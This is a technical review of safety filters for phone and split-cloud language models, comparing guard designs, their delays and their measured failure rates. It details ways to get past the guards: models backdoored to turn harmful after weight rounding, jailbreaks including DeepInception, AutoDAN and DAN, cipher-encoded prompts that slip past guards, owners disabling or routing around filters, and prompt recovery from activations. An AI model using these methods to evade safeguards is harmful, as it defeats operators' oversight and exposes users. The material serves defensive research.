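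An attacker can also create the weakness deliberately. Nakka and colleagues cite earlier work by Egashira and colleagues on models that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. This is possible because many weights round to the same value. In the example above, everything from 0.25 to 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can therefore choose harmful rounded weights, then look for full-precision weights that round to them but make the model appear safe. A user who downloads the model and rounds it for a phone gets the harmful version.

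PrismML tested Bonsai on 15 benchmarks, but none of them measures refusals. Compression lowered its average maths score only from 95.3 to 91.7, while its instruction-following score fell from 78.4 to 65.8. Compression can therefore harm some abilities much more than others, so a good overall average is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Checking only the prompt

Nakka and colleagues' guard, LiteLMGuard, is a text classifier that reads the prompt and decides whether the main model should answer. It is independent of the main model, so it still works if rounding or an attacker has damaged that model's refusals. Its 15 million weights would take up about 60 MB even at 32 bits each.

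The researchers trained the classifier on 2,440 prompts written by GPT-4o. For each of 61 categories of harm, they asked GPT-4o for 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it couldn't. The classifier correctly labeled 97.75% of test prompts from the same collection. It wrongly refused either 2.92% or 1.61% of the harmless prompts, depending on which label the researchers counted as positive. It may do worse with real users, who word their questions in more varied ways than a single model does.

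The researchers also gave seven small models on a phone 170 harmful instructions from two independent sets, first directly and then using two known jailbreak methods, DeepInception and AutoDAN. DeepInception hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, while AutoDAN evolves a prompt through repeated changes. LiteLMGuard reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average and stopped every DeepInception prompt. Its overall filtering accuracy was 94%, but this doesn't measure false refusals because all the prompts were harmful.

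LiteLMGuard took about 135 milliseconds per prompt, averaged over a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, which is much faster than Meta's guard. But LiteLMGuard never checks the model's answer, so an innocent-looking prompt that leads the model to write something dangerous gets through. Both jailbreak methods were designed to fool language models, not this classifier. An attacker who had the classifier could reword a prompt until it passed, which the researchers didn't test.

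### Moving the guard into the main model

Alfarra and colleagues tried to get a guard's protection without running a second model. They put 100 extra lists of numbers, called soft prompts, in front of the ones that represent the user's tokens, and trained the soft prompts without changing the model's own weights. Soft prompts act somewhat like an instruction to refuse dangerous requests, but they don't have to correspond to any words.

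For each training prompt, *x*, the main model writes an answer, *y*. A guard then estimates the probability, *a*, that the answer is safe. Training adjusts the soft prompts to reduce this quantity:

*L = −a · min(0, log q(y) − log a) − (1 − a) · min(0, log q(r) − log(1 − a))*

Here *q* is the probability the model with soft prompts assigns to a response, and *r* is a fixed refusal. If the guard gives an answer *y* a 90% probability of being safe, training pushes the model to keep giving that answer, and the first term stops pushing once *q(y)* reaches 0.9. If the guard gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe, training mostly pushes the model towards the refusal. The phone doesn't need the guard after training.

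The paper also proves a limit on how differently the two systems can behave. If *D* is the total variation distance between their responses to a prompt (0 if they respond identically, 1 if they never overlap), then the average of any score between −1 and 1 differs by at most 2*D*. A small *D* would therefore guarantee similar safety. But training makes *D* small only on average over the training prompts, and an attacker will look for prompts where it's large.

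The training data was 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. For the main test, the researchers used 400 harmful prompts from another dataset, HarmBench, and had a larger Llama Guard model judge the answers. Llama 3 1B responded safely to 71% of the prompts by itself and 99% with a separate guard. On Gemma and Llama 3 3B, soft prompts raised the share of safe responses by about 20 percentage points.

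The gain looks smaller when the judge is a model from a different company. IBM's Granite Guardian rated the 1B model safe 92.25% of the time without the soft prompts and 98.25% with them. The 3B model rose from 95.75% to 98.5%. The soft prompts were trained using a Llama Guard model, so a related judge may overestimate the gain.

On 2,000 safe prompts, Llama 3 3B refused 27.25% by itself, 35.9% with a separate guard and 36.1% with soft prompts. The high baseline suggests that many of these prompts resembled harmful ones. A variant of the method trained with a different measure of distance, KL divergence, refused 84.6%. In tests of usefulness on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, soft prompts lowered the share of school maths problems the model solved from 52.5% to 48.5%, and the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction from 58.4% to 53.5%.

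Alfarra and colleagues' method needs only 9 to 10% more arithmetic per token and less than 1% more memory. They don't report the delay in seconds, but the user doesn't have to wait for a second model to read the answer.

The researchers also tried a jailbreak called Do Anything Now. Safe responses rose from 37% to 77%, so almost a quarter of the attempts still worked. They didn't test an attacker who designs prompts to get around the soft prompts, and they expect that a strong attacker with access to the weights could break the system.

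### A guard that remembers what the user asked for

The guards above check text, but some phone models act as agents, tapping buttons and filling in forms. A tap on "Confirm" may do what the user wanted, or it may send money to a thief. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guard that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to a number in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2, but at step 6 something on the screen misleads it into selecting a different recipient. The guard keeps only the last three steps in full, so it no longer has the message. MobileGrail therefore updates a short written record at every step. One part lists what the user has authorised, including details the agent looked up, such as the phone number. Another lists instructions that came from the screen and actions that conflict with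 the user's request. A third lists what the agent has finished, so that the guard can detect a repeated payment.

MobileGrail also judges separately whether an action itself causes harm and whether to stop the agent now. For example, selecting the wrong recipient for a payment doesn't move any money, so the guard should label that action safe, but it may already block the agent. It must block by the time the agent is about to confirm the payment. During the last stage of training, the guard gains 2 points for blocking the harmful action and loses 2 for allowing it. It loses 1 point for blocking before there is a good reason. Between the first good reason and the harmful action, its timing doesn't affect its score.

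The researchers built or modified 32 apps to record the effect of every action, and kept nine of them out of training. The training data covers 21,605 steps in 2,239 tasks, with explanations written by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The main test has 210 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each. Of the harmful tasks, 165 are in apps the guard hadn't seen in training. MobileGrail blocked 76.2% of the harmful actions and interrupted 15.7% of the harmless tasks. The same 2-billion-weight model without this training blocked 64.5% and interrupted 75.7%. Gemini did better, blocking 95.5% and interrupting 7.6%, but it runs in the cloud, so the phone would have to send it every screen.

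The researchers tested versions of the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, with one action in each pair authorised and the other not. The version with the full record judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 for a version without the list of authorised and unauthorised details.

Zhang and colleagues also had MobileGrail monitor an agent as it worked on the 110 tasks of GhostEI-Bench, a public benchmark. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Completions can rise because the guard explains each block to the agent, which then returns to the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because the benchmark counts attacks interrupted by the guard as partly successful. Excluding tasks that failed for ordinary reasons, the share with at least a partly successful attack therefore fell less, from 34.2% to 26.6%.

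On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, a 4-bit version took a median of 4.7 seconds per action, which would add about a minute and a half to a task with 20 actions. This version skipped the last stage of training and blocked 71.4% of the harmful actions in the main test. It used 3.67 GiB (3.9 GB) of memory, as much as Bonsai's weights, so the two wouldn't fit together in the iPhone's 6 GB. A smaller guard with 1.6 billion weights used 1.10 GiB (1.2 GB) and would fit alongside Bonsai, but it was slower, at 5.64 seconds per action. Even with full training and no rounding, it blocked only 58.3% of the harmful actions.

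The researchers generated their training attacks automatically and reused the strategies that worked against agents. Their main tests don't include an attacker who studies MobileGrail and designs screens to fool it. Such an attacker might try to get a false instruction into the list of authorised actions, where it would mislead the guard for the rest of the task.

### Combining checks

A phone could run several cheap checks instead of one expensive guard, but the result depends on how they fit together. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, surrounded a 4-billion-weight model with an input check, a step that identifies the user's intent, a document search and an output check. They then removed parts of the system and tried the 400 HarmBench prompts:

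| Checks in use | Successful attacks | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 0.25% | 297 ms |
| Input only | 0.25% | 286 ms |
| Output only | 6.75% | 4,008 ms |
| Neither | 16.5% | 2,436 ms |

The output check was useful only when the input check was missing. The input check also saved time, because a rejected prompt never reaches the main model. But most prompts in ordinary use are harmless and would go through every stage. HarmBench's prompts are also openly harmful, which gives input checks an advantage.

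In another test, the input check recorded its rejections but didn't enforce them, so only the later stages could stop a request. The share of harmful requests the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. The output check's jobs include comparing an answer with the documents the system found. When the researchers hid those documents from it, the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

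The order of the rules within a single check also matters. SAFESHIELD's input check first admits any prompt that matches a pattern typical of harmless questions, without running its other rules or its jailbreak detector. This reduces false refusals, but an attacker who learned the patterns could word a harmful request to match one. On a set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the whole system blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and 10.5% of the harmless ones. The main model alone refused 69.0% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

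Zhou and colleagues wrote 107 prompts designed to evade filters, using misspellings, jailbreaks and other languages, and SAFESHIELD blocked 104 of them. This is closer to testing against an adapting attacker than most of the phone guards' tests, but the prompts were a fixed list, which the researchers say doesn't guarantee coverage.

The SAFESHIELD paper includes no phone tests, and one of the system's checks would be very slow on a phone. To detect invented facts, the output check has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. With Bonsai on an iPhone, five extra 200-token answers would take about a minute and a half.

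### Guards for willing users and guards against owners

MobileGrail protects a phone's owner from strangers. The owner wants the payment to reach the right person and has no reason to remove the guard. The attacker can put text on the screen but doesn't control the phone's software. Zhang and colleagues plan to publish the guard's weights, though, so the attacker may have a copy and could test a fake website on it before sending anyone the link.

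LiteLMGuard has a harder job because it is supposed to restrain the person who installed it. In Nakka and colleagues' scenario, the user downloads a model that turns out to answer anything, becomes curious and starts asking for dangerous information. The researchers' chat app has a setting that turns LiteLMGuard off, which they needed for their comparisons. A user could also bypass the guard by opening the model in a different app.

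Soft prompts work inside the main model, but they are no harder to remove than Llama Guard, a separate file that an altered app can stop calling. They leave the main model's weights unchanged, so an owner who omits the 100 extra lists of numbers gets the original model back. To withstand tampering by the owner, any of these guards would have to share protected memory with the main model, as in TZ-LLM. Even then, a guard can miss harmful prompts, and researchers have proved limits on filters that have much less computing power than the model they guard.

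False alarms are the more likely reason for a willing user to turn a guard off. MobileGrail interrupted about one in six harmless tasks in its test, but those tasks were chosen to look like attacks. Everyday use should cause fewer interruptions, but none of these studies measured how many interruptions people would tolerate before removing the guard.

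## Inference split between device, edge node and cloud: where a filter can read the text

An owner who has the whole model on a phone can remove any safety filter that runs beside it. The operator can prevent this with split inference, which means shipping only part of the model and running the rest on a server. The owner can't get an answer without the server, so the server can refuse a request. But many split systems also aim to keep the user's text from the server, which would prevent a text filter there from checking it.

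### Which machine has the weights and the text

Chen and colleagues sort edge systems into four arrangements. The simplest puts the whole model on one edge node. In vertical collaboration, a device, an edge server and the cloud each run part of the model. In horizontal collaboration, several similar machines split the model, often with each running a few consecutive layers. Hybrid systems combine vertical and horizontal collaboration.

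| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who has the prompt | Who has only activations | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge node | The node | The node | Nobody | The node |
| Device runs the first layers | Device has a few layers, cloud has the rest | Device | Nobody (the cloud has activations and the answer) | Cloud, then device |
| Device runs the first and last layers | Device has both ends, cloud has the middle | Device | Cloud | Device |
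| Chain of peers | Each peer has its own layers | First peer | Middle peers | First and last peers |
| Hybrid | Each machine has its own share | Machine that runs the first layers | Machines in the middle | Machine that runs the last layers |

A text filter is easiest to put on a single node, but that node's owner can copy the whole model. In a chain of peers, each owner can copy only some layers, although owners who cooperate could reassemble the model. The first peer has both the prompt and the answer because each new token goes back to the start of the chain.

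### A design that keeps the prompt on the device

In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues presented a system in which the user's device (the endpoint) keeps the written prompt and picks every token of the answer. They tested it with a model of about 7 billion weights. The cloud holds all the decoder layers, which make up most of the model. The endpoint holds the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, a small drafting model, and a thin slice of the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens.

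The endpoint splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their embeddings, rounds these to 8 bits and sends them to the cloud over an encrypted connection. It also specifies how much of the earlier conversation the cloud may reuse from the key-value cache. The cloud decrypts the embeddings, runs its layers and returns the result, *h*, which has 4,096 numbers for each token.

The two machines then share the work of scoring 150,000 possible tokens. The endpoint uses 96 of the numbers in *h*, and the cloud uses the other 4,000:

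*z = h_end W_end + h_cloud W_cloud + b*

Here *z* is the list of scores, *W_end* and *W_cloud* are the two parts of the last layer's weights, and *b* is a set of constants. The cloud sends its part of the scores to the endpoint, which adds its own part, rules out tokens from languages the user hasn't selected, and picks a token from the rest. The written prompt and the complete scores never leave the endpoint.

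A text filter in the cloud does have text to read, because the endpoint sends each chosen token to the cloud, with up to five guesses at the tokens that will follow. The cloud checks the guesses and keeps the correct ones, which saves round trips. By the end, it has received the whole answer. Li and colleagues include these tokens in their list of what the cloud can observe.

Because the cloud receives each token of the answer, a filter there could read the answer and stop the request if the text became dangerous. The owner couldn't get around this by sending false tokens, because the cloud would then continue the false text instead of the real answer. The owner could still ask the model to answer in a code that the filter doesn't recognise. The endpoint can also display each token before the cloud receives it, so the user may read some dangerous text before the filter stops the answer.

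The prompt may not be secret either. The cloud has to turn the tokens it receives into lists of numbers, so it presumably has a copy of the endpoint's table. It could then recover the prompt's text by looking up its numbers in that table, unless the endpoint changes them first. Li and colleagues don't test this attack, and they say their design gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

They also trust the endpoint and treat the cloud as the party that might snoop, so they don't consider an endpoint owner who wants the weights. That owner can't reach the decoder layers but may be able to recover the last layer. An endpoint with a GPU receives both *h* and the cloud's part of the scores. An owner who recorded these for a little over 4,000 tokens, about 32 answers of the length in the tests, could estimate *W_cloud*, which has about 600 million weights, by solving simultaneous equations. The rounding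 would make the copy inexact.

### When the cloud receives no tokens

In Cunningham's (2026) *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, the user's machine runs both ends of the model. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, these are the first two and last two layers, along with the steps that turn tokens into numbers and back. The cloud runs the 28 layers in between. It receives about 8 KB of activations per token and returns the same amount, so a text filter there would have no text to read.

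The activations still carry information about the text. Cunningham trained a small network to guess tokens from them, and it was right 58.8% of the time. When the user's machine ran the first eight layers, accuracy fell to 34.8%. The network had fewer than 900 training examples and guessed each token separately, so a better attack would probably recover more. Cunningham also assumes that the cloud doesn't have the weights of the local layers. If the model is public, this is true only if the user retrains those layers privately.

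In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) tested whether a server that has all the weights can recover a user's prompt from the activations it receives. Their attack starts with random numbers in place of the prompt and runs them through the device's layers. It adjusts the numbers until the resulting activations match the ones the server received, then replaces each list of numbers with the closest token. With five layers on the device, the attack recovered about 99% of the tokens given to an 8-billion-weight model. Fan and Wang estimate that a 100-token prompt takes 20 to 40 seconds on one gaming GPU, although they report an average of 7.2 minutes per prompt in their comparison with other attacks.

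Adding random noise to the activations didn't help much. On a smaller model, 94.5% of the tokens the attack recovered were still correct at the second-strongest noise level. The strongest level stopped the attack but also ruined the model's answers. Fan and Wang's defence aims the noise in the directions that disrupt the reconstruction most. In one example, the recovered prompt was gibberish and the model still answered the question.

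Peers in a chain can run similar attacks on each other. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) recovered at least 88.4% of tokens from the activations that one participant passes to the next. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), the attacker sends their own prompts through the system, records the activations that reach their node, and trains a model to reconstruct prompts from activations.

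An operator could use the same methods to rebuild a prompt and run a text filter on it. This would be too slow to block a request, though it might work for checking a sample of requests afterwards. It would also defeat the purpose of the split for users who chose it for privacy.

An activation probe is faster because it doesn't need the text. *PGuard* (2026) presents one that runs on the same machine as the model and classifies the prompt before the answer begins. It can check all traffic and send only flagged content to a slower guard. In Cunningham's system, that second guard would need text that the cloud doesn't have. A user's private changes to the local layers might make a probe trained on the original model less accurate. If a moving phone switches to another edge node, any running record the probe keeps of the conversation has to move to the new node.

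*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe works with only one model and can't reject a prompt before that model starts processing it. A separate filter placed in front of the model can reject a prompt before processing starts and works with any model, but it needs the prompt as text.

### SWARM-LLM: checking the prompt before choosing a machine

SWARM-LLM (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026), designed for places such as factories and university helpdesks, keeps several complete models on different machines and chooses between them for each prompt. A gateway on the site receives every prompt in full and can use small models on nearby machines or a large one in the cloud.

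The gateway first estimates the probability that a prompt is risky, for example because it contains personal information or asks for something harmful. If the probability is above 0.7, the gateway sends the prompt to the cloud. Otherwise, a small model drafts an answer and the gateway calculates an uncertainty score, *U*. If *U* is low, the user gets that answer. If it is high, the prompt goes to the cloud.

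For scores in between, the gateway sends the prompt to other small models on the site. It groups identical answers and weights each answer by 1 − *U*, where *U* is the score of the model that produced it. If one group has a large enough share of the total weight, the user gets that group's answer. Otherwise, the gateway sends the prompt to the cloud.

Zhou and colleagues treat whether to admit a prompt and where to send it as separate decisions. While the cloud is available, SWARM-LLM's safety check decides only where to send a prompt and relies on the cloud model to refuse. This is reasonable for harmful requests if the larger model handles them better, but odd for personal information, because the most sensitive prompts are then the ones that leave the site.

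Dahshan and colleagues tested the system with three small models on one desktop computer and a 70-billion-parameter model in the cloud. Their 50 prompts consisted of 20 easy questions, 20 hard ones and 10 that tested safety.

| | One small model | Cloud only | SWARM-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.05 s | 4.47 s | 5.08 s |
| Prompts sent to the cloud | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Easy questions correct | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
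| Hard questions correct | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

SWARM-LLM answered only one more question correctly than the small model did, which could easily be chance. It was slower than using the cloud for everything because it often tried the small models first. The times don't include wireless delays between machines, since all the small models ran on the same computer. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact expected words.

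The formula for *U* may be part of the problem. Its main term averages −*p* log *p* over the answer, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. This is small when *p* is close to either 1 or 0, so an answer made of very unlikely tokens can appear certain. Only six of the 40 ordinary questions reached the cloud.

Eight of the ten safety prompts did. Dahshan and colleagues didn't score the answers to these prompts, so the test shows where the prompts went but not whether the answers were safe.

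### Cloudflare's gateway filter

Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering websites, offers a filter called Guardrails in AI Gateway, a service that passes messages between an app and the company that runs its model. As Liao describes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, the gateway checks each prompt with a version of Llama Guard that has 8 billion weights and runs on Cloudflare's own GPUs. For each type of hazard, the app's developer can choose to ignore it, flag it in a log or block it. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so the developer doesn't pay for an answer. The gateway can check answers in the same way before they reach the user.

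According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated in August 2026, the check typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request, and more for long texts, which the gateway splits into pieces. The main guard covers 13 hazard categories and eight languages. A separate, much smaller model screens for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions.

If the guard doesn't respond, the gateway rejects the request when the developer has set at least one category to "block". If categories are only set to "flag", the request continues unchecked. Developers who only want a log may prefer this, but the log will have gaps whenever the guard is down.

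Streaming creates a bigger gap because many apps display an answer as the model writes it, and Guardrails doesn't yet support this. If the app uses Cloudflare's gateway address, the gateway collects the whole answer, checks it and sends it in one piece. If the app uses Cloudflare's general programming interface, the user receives the full stream and the guard's verdict only goes into the log. A developer using this interface could therefore set a category to "block" and still send users answers in that category. The gateway checks the prompt in both cases.

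Guardrails also skips answers from model types it doesn't recognise. When a model returns a link to an image, Guardrails checks the text of the link but not the image.

Cloudflare also sells a filter for companies that run their own models. According to Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the filter uses Llama Guard to check prompts before they reach the model.

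### Holding text back while the model writes

Some products show a streamed answer before a filter has approved it. Portkey, another gateway company, describes a setting in which the user's app receives the complete answer first and the filter's result afterwards. It is then up to the app how to respond, and the user may already have read the whole answer. OpenAI's library of filters waits for all checks by default, and its documentation, *Streaming vs Blocking*, describes streaming as faster but less safe.

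Some streaming filters check every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that receives the prompt at the same time as the main model and then classifies each new token of the answer. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that this method is weak because the filter can't take later words into account. An answer that begins "Mixing bleach and ammonia" may continue with instructions or with a warning. A filter that has to decide too early will block some harmless answers and miss some attacks.

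*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. It holds each sentence in a buffer while a guard model with 4 billion weights reads the answer so far and the main model writes the next sentence. If the guard approves the text, the user sees the sentence. If not, the answer stops there, although the user keeps any earlier sentences.

Across five test sets, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. It also stopped 7.41% of safe answers. Yu and colleagues trained it on partial answers as well as complete ones so that it could judge unfinished text. On one of the test sets, this raised the share of unsafe answers it caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

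Each check took 36 milliseconds on average. A typical answer had 16 pieces of about ten tokens each, so pausing the main model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model wrote the next piece reduced the added delay to 36 milliseconds, because only the last check ran after the model had finished writing. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote faster than the guard could check, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying answers at set speeds rather than by measuring a live service.

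### A delay budget

These figures roughly estimate how long a user would wait. With a GPU in the endpoint, Li and colleagues' system took 96 milliseconds per token, or 12.3 seconds for a 128-token answer. The table adds Cloudflare's 500 milliseconds for a prompt check and Yu and colleagues' 36 milliseconds for each answer check, with the answer checked in 13 pieces. The total excludes the time to process the prompt.

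| Checks | First words appear | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 s | 12.3 s |
| Prompt only, at a gateway | 0.6 s | 12.8 s |
| Each sentence, while the model writes the next | 1.0 s | 12.3 s |
| Each sentence, with the model paused | 1.0 s | 12.8 s |
| Whole answer before release | 12.3 s | 12.3 s |
| Prompt at a gateway, then each sentence while the model writes | 1.5 s | 12.8 s |

Sentence checks add almost no time to the total here because the model needs nearly a second to write each piece. Even with the guard on another machine, the 20-millisecond round trip in Li and colleagues' tests would fit easily into that second. Holding the whole answer makes the user wait far longer, although the check itself is just as fast. The gateway check would also require sending the prompt as text, which this system was built to avoid.

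Meta's phone guard takes up to 2.5 seconds per check. At that speed, the checks would fall behind the model, and the full answer would take about 33 seconds to appear.

Even 96 milliseconds is slow for a model of this size. Li and colleagues report 239 milliseconds per token for running everything in the cloud, but Cunningham gives 30 to 60 tokens per second, or 17 to 33 milliseconds per token, as typical for a cloud service. Li and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary split system, which took 178 milliseconds, is probably a better measure of what the design achieves. Cunningham's own system took 120 milliseconds per token, including 77 for the network round trip.

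### Who can bypass each check, and what happens offline

| Where the check runs | Who can bypass it | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| At entry, on the device or a local gateway | The machine's owner, or anyone who can reach the model another way | The check still works |
| At entry, in the cloud | Anyone who can reach the model another way | The check is unavailable, and so is any cloud model |
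| Between nodes, on activations | Whoever controls the node with the probe | The split model stops |
| On the answer, before release or during streaming | Whoever controls the machine that picks the tokens or holds them back | A local check still works, and a cloud check stops |

The table leaves out users who find wording that a filter misses.

SCC DigitalHub, a software project that documents filter designs, recommends a separate gateway instead of a filter built into the app when the operator needs a check that nobody can bypass. But users can still bypass the gateway if the model also accepts requests from elsewhere. In SWARM-LLM's prototype, each small model ran as its own network service, so a user who could reach one directly could bypass the gateway. If an app contains a key for the model provider's service, a user could extract the key and bypass Cloudflare's gateway. The operator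 can prevent this by keeping the key on the gateway and making the model reject requests that don't come from the gateway.

How well the operator can check the answer depends on which machine picks the tokens. If the cloud picks them, the operator can hold back each sentence until the guard approves it, and the device's owner can't interfere. In Li and colleagues' system and in Cunningham's, the device picks the tokens, so its owner can switch off the buffer and read the text immediately. A cloud filter could still stop the rest of the answer in Li and colleagues' system, but in Cunningham's the cloud would have to rely on a probe.

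A split model also can't run offline, so an owner can't avoid the cloud's checks by disconnecting the device. Many products would instead switch to a small local model when the device is offline. The owner could then avoid every cloud check by turning off the network, leaving only the local model's refusals and guards. SWARM-LLM partly addresses this. When its cloud model is unavailable, the gateway refuses a flagged prompt or gives a safe local answer, but a risky prompt that the classifier misses still goes to the small models.

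## A proof about filters weaker than the model they guard

A guard model that fits on a phone is often much smaller than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit this by disguising a request so that only the larger model can understand it. For example, a simple cipher shifts each letter one place along the alphabet, turning "bomb" into "cpnc". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a cipher of this kind to get forbidden answers from Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

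Developers can train a guard to recognise simple ciphers, but training can't solve the problem for every model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that a filter with much less computing power than the model can't tell from harmless ones.

### The setting

The main theorem concerns an input filter. Its developers can try any prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter can't use the model's weights. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, because a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless.

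Suppose the model can take about *t* steps of calculation per token. The theorem covers filters that take fewer than about *t^ε* steps, where *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1 whose value the proof doesn't give. If *ε* were ½ and *t* were a million, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a thousand steps.

Ball and colleagues consider such a gap realistic because a filter as large as the main model would be slow and expensive. They also point out in the first version of the paper that an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the main model could use the filter's underlying model instead.

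### A message locked behind a calculation

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, however many processors the solver has. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996. Its creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is:

*s = r^(2^t)* (mod *n*)

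Someone who has only *n* and *r* must square *r*, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this *t* times. Extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The creator, who knows the primes, can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

With *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, *n* is 77. If *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60 and gets a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4 = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but in practice *n* is far too large to factor.

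Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, although decades of use in cryptography support the assumption. A large quantum computer could break the puzzle. Cryptographers have designed other puzzles, based on Learning with Errors, that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues haven't extended their full proof to these puzzles.

### How an attacker hides the prompt

The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the puzzle's solution as the key. A filter might reject a long string of random-looking characters, so the attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted prompt inside ordinary text.

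Language models use random bits to choose among possible tokens. The attacker takes a model that writes harmless prompts and replaces its random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted prompt. The model might then write a request for a poem. To anyone who can't solve the puzzle, the substituted bits look random, so the request looks like any other the model might write.

The model that receives the request has to recover those bits from the text, and a single token may not be enough to identify them. Suppose a token has a probability of ¼, so the bits 00 select it and 01, 10 or 11 select something else. If the text contains something else, the bits could be any of those three pairs. Ball and colleagues' method uses the remaining uncertainty to help choose each next token, so the later tokens show which pair was correct.

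Because *n* is a product of two primes, it isn't completely random, so the attacker instead includes a shortened hash of *n*, which looks random. The receiving model tries each value of *n* that fits the hash, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and answers it. If it finds no harmful prompt, it answers the visible text as usual. Even a filter programmed with this procedure doesn't have time to do the squarings.

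### The formal statement

Let *M* be a language model, *G* a generator of harmless prompts, and *S* a set of harmful prompts. The security parameter *λ* sets the size of the numbers in the puzzle. Under the conditions below, there is an altered model *M′* and an attacker's prompt generator *G′* such that, for every harmful prompt *m* in *S*:

*M′(G′(m)) ≈ M(m)*

*Pr[M′(z) = M(z)] ≥ 1 − λ^(−Ω(1))*, for a prompt *z* from *G*

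*|Pr[F rejects G′(m)] − Pr[F rejects G]| ≤ λ^(−Ω(1))*, for every filter *F* that runs in *o(t^ε)* steps

The first line means that *M′* answers the disguised prompt almost exactly as *M* would answer the harmful prompt. The second means that *M′* nearly always behaves like *M* on harmless prompts. The third means that the filter rejects disguised prompts about as often as it rejects harmless ones. Here *λ^(−Ω(1))* is an error that shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/*λ*, and *o(t^ε)* means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t^ε*.

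The harmless prompts must vary enough to hide a puzzle, and harmful prompts must be rare among the possible hidden messages so that *M′* seldom decodes one by accident. The length of the hidden message grows only with the logarithm of *λ*, so the theorem as stated lets an attacker choose from a limited list of harmful prompts rather than write an arbitrary request.

### Existence is not a failure rate

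The attack requires somebody to build *M′* to look for hidden puzzles. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the theorem doesn't show that every deployed model is already vulnerable to this attack. Quanta Magazine's headline therefore overstates the result.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) accept in the first version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that *M′* may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The 2026 version has a better argument. An outside body that can't inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works for any model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. The argument applies to a gateway such as Cloudflare's, which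 filters traffic for other companies' models. An operator that trained its own model has much less reason to worry about *M′*.

Two related theorems cover models with a deliberate backdoor. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter with a practical running time can detect the disguised prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles do, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

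Ball and colleagues tested how well real filters catch disguised prompts by running 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two guards, first as plain text and then in several encodings. The table gives the share that got past each guard.

| Encoding | Llama Guard 2, 8B | ShieldGemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 79.5% |
| ASCII codes | 66.2% | 78.4% |
| Caesar cipher (shifted letters) | 88.1% | 91.9% |
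| Morse code | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| Substitution cipher | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| Unicode | 78.4% | 88.0% |

Encoding helped the attacker in nine of the ten comparisons. But these figures don't measure how often a model went on to decode the prompt and give a harmful answer. The researchers give only two examples of that, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The theorem also doesn't explain why so many plain prompts passed, since there was nothing to decode. Those were ordinary classification errors, which more computing power might or might not have prevented.

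### When the harm is in the answer

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which read both the prompt and the answer. It holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but it requires a stronger assumption about harm.

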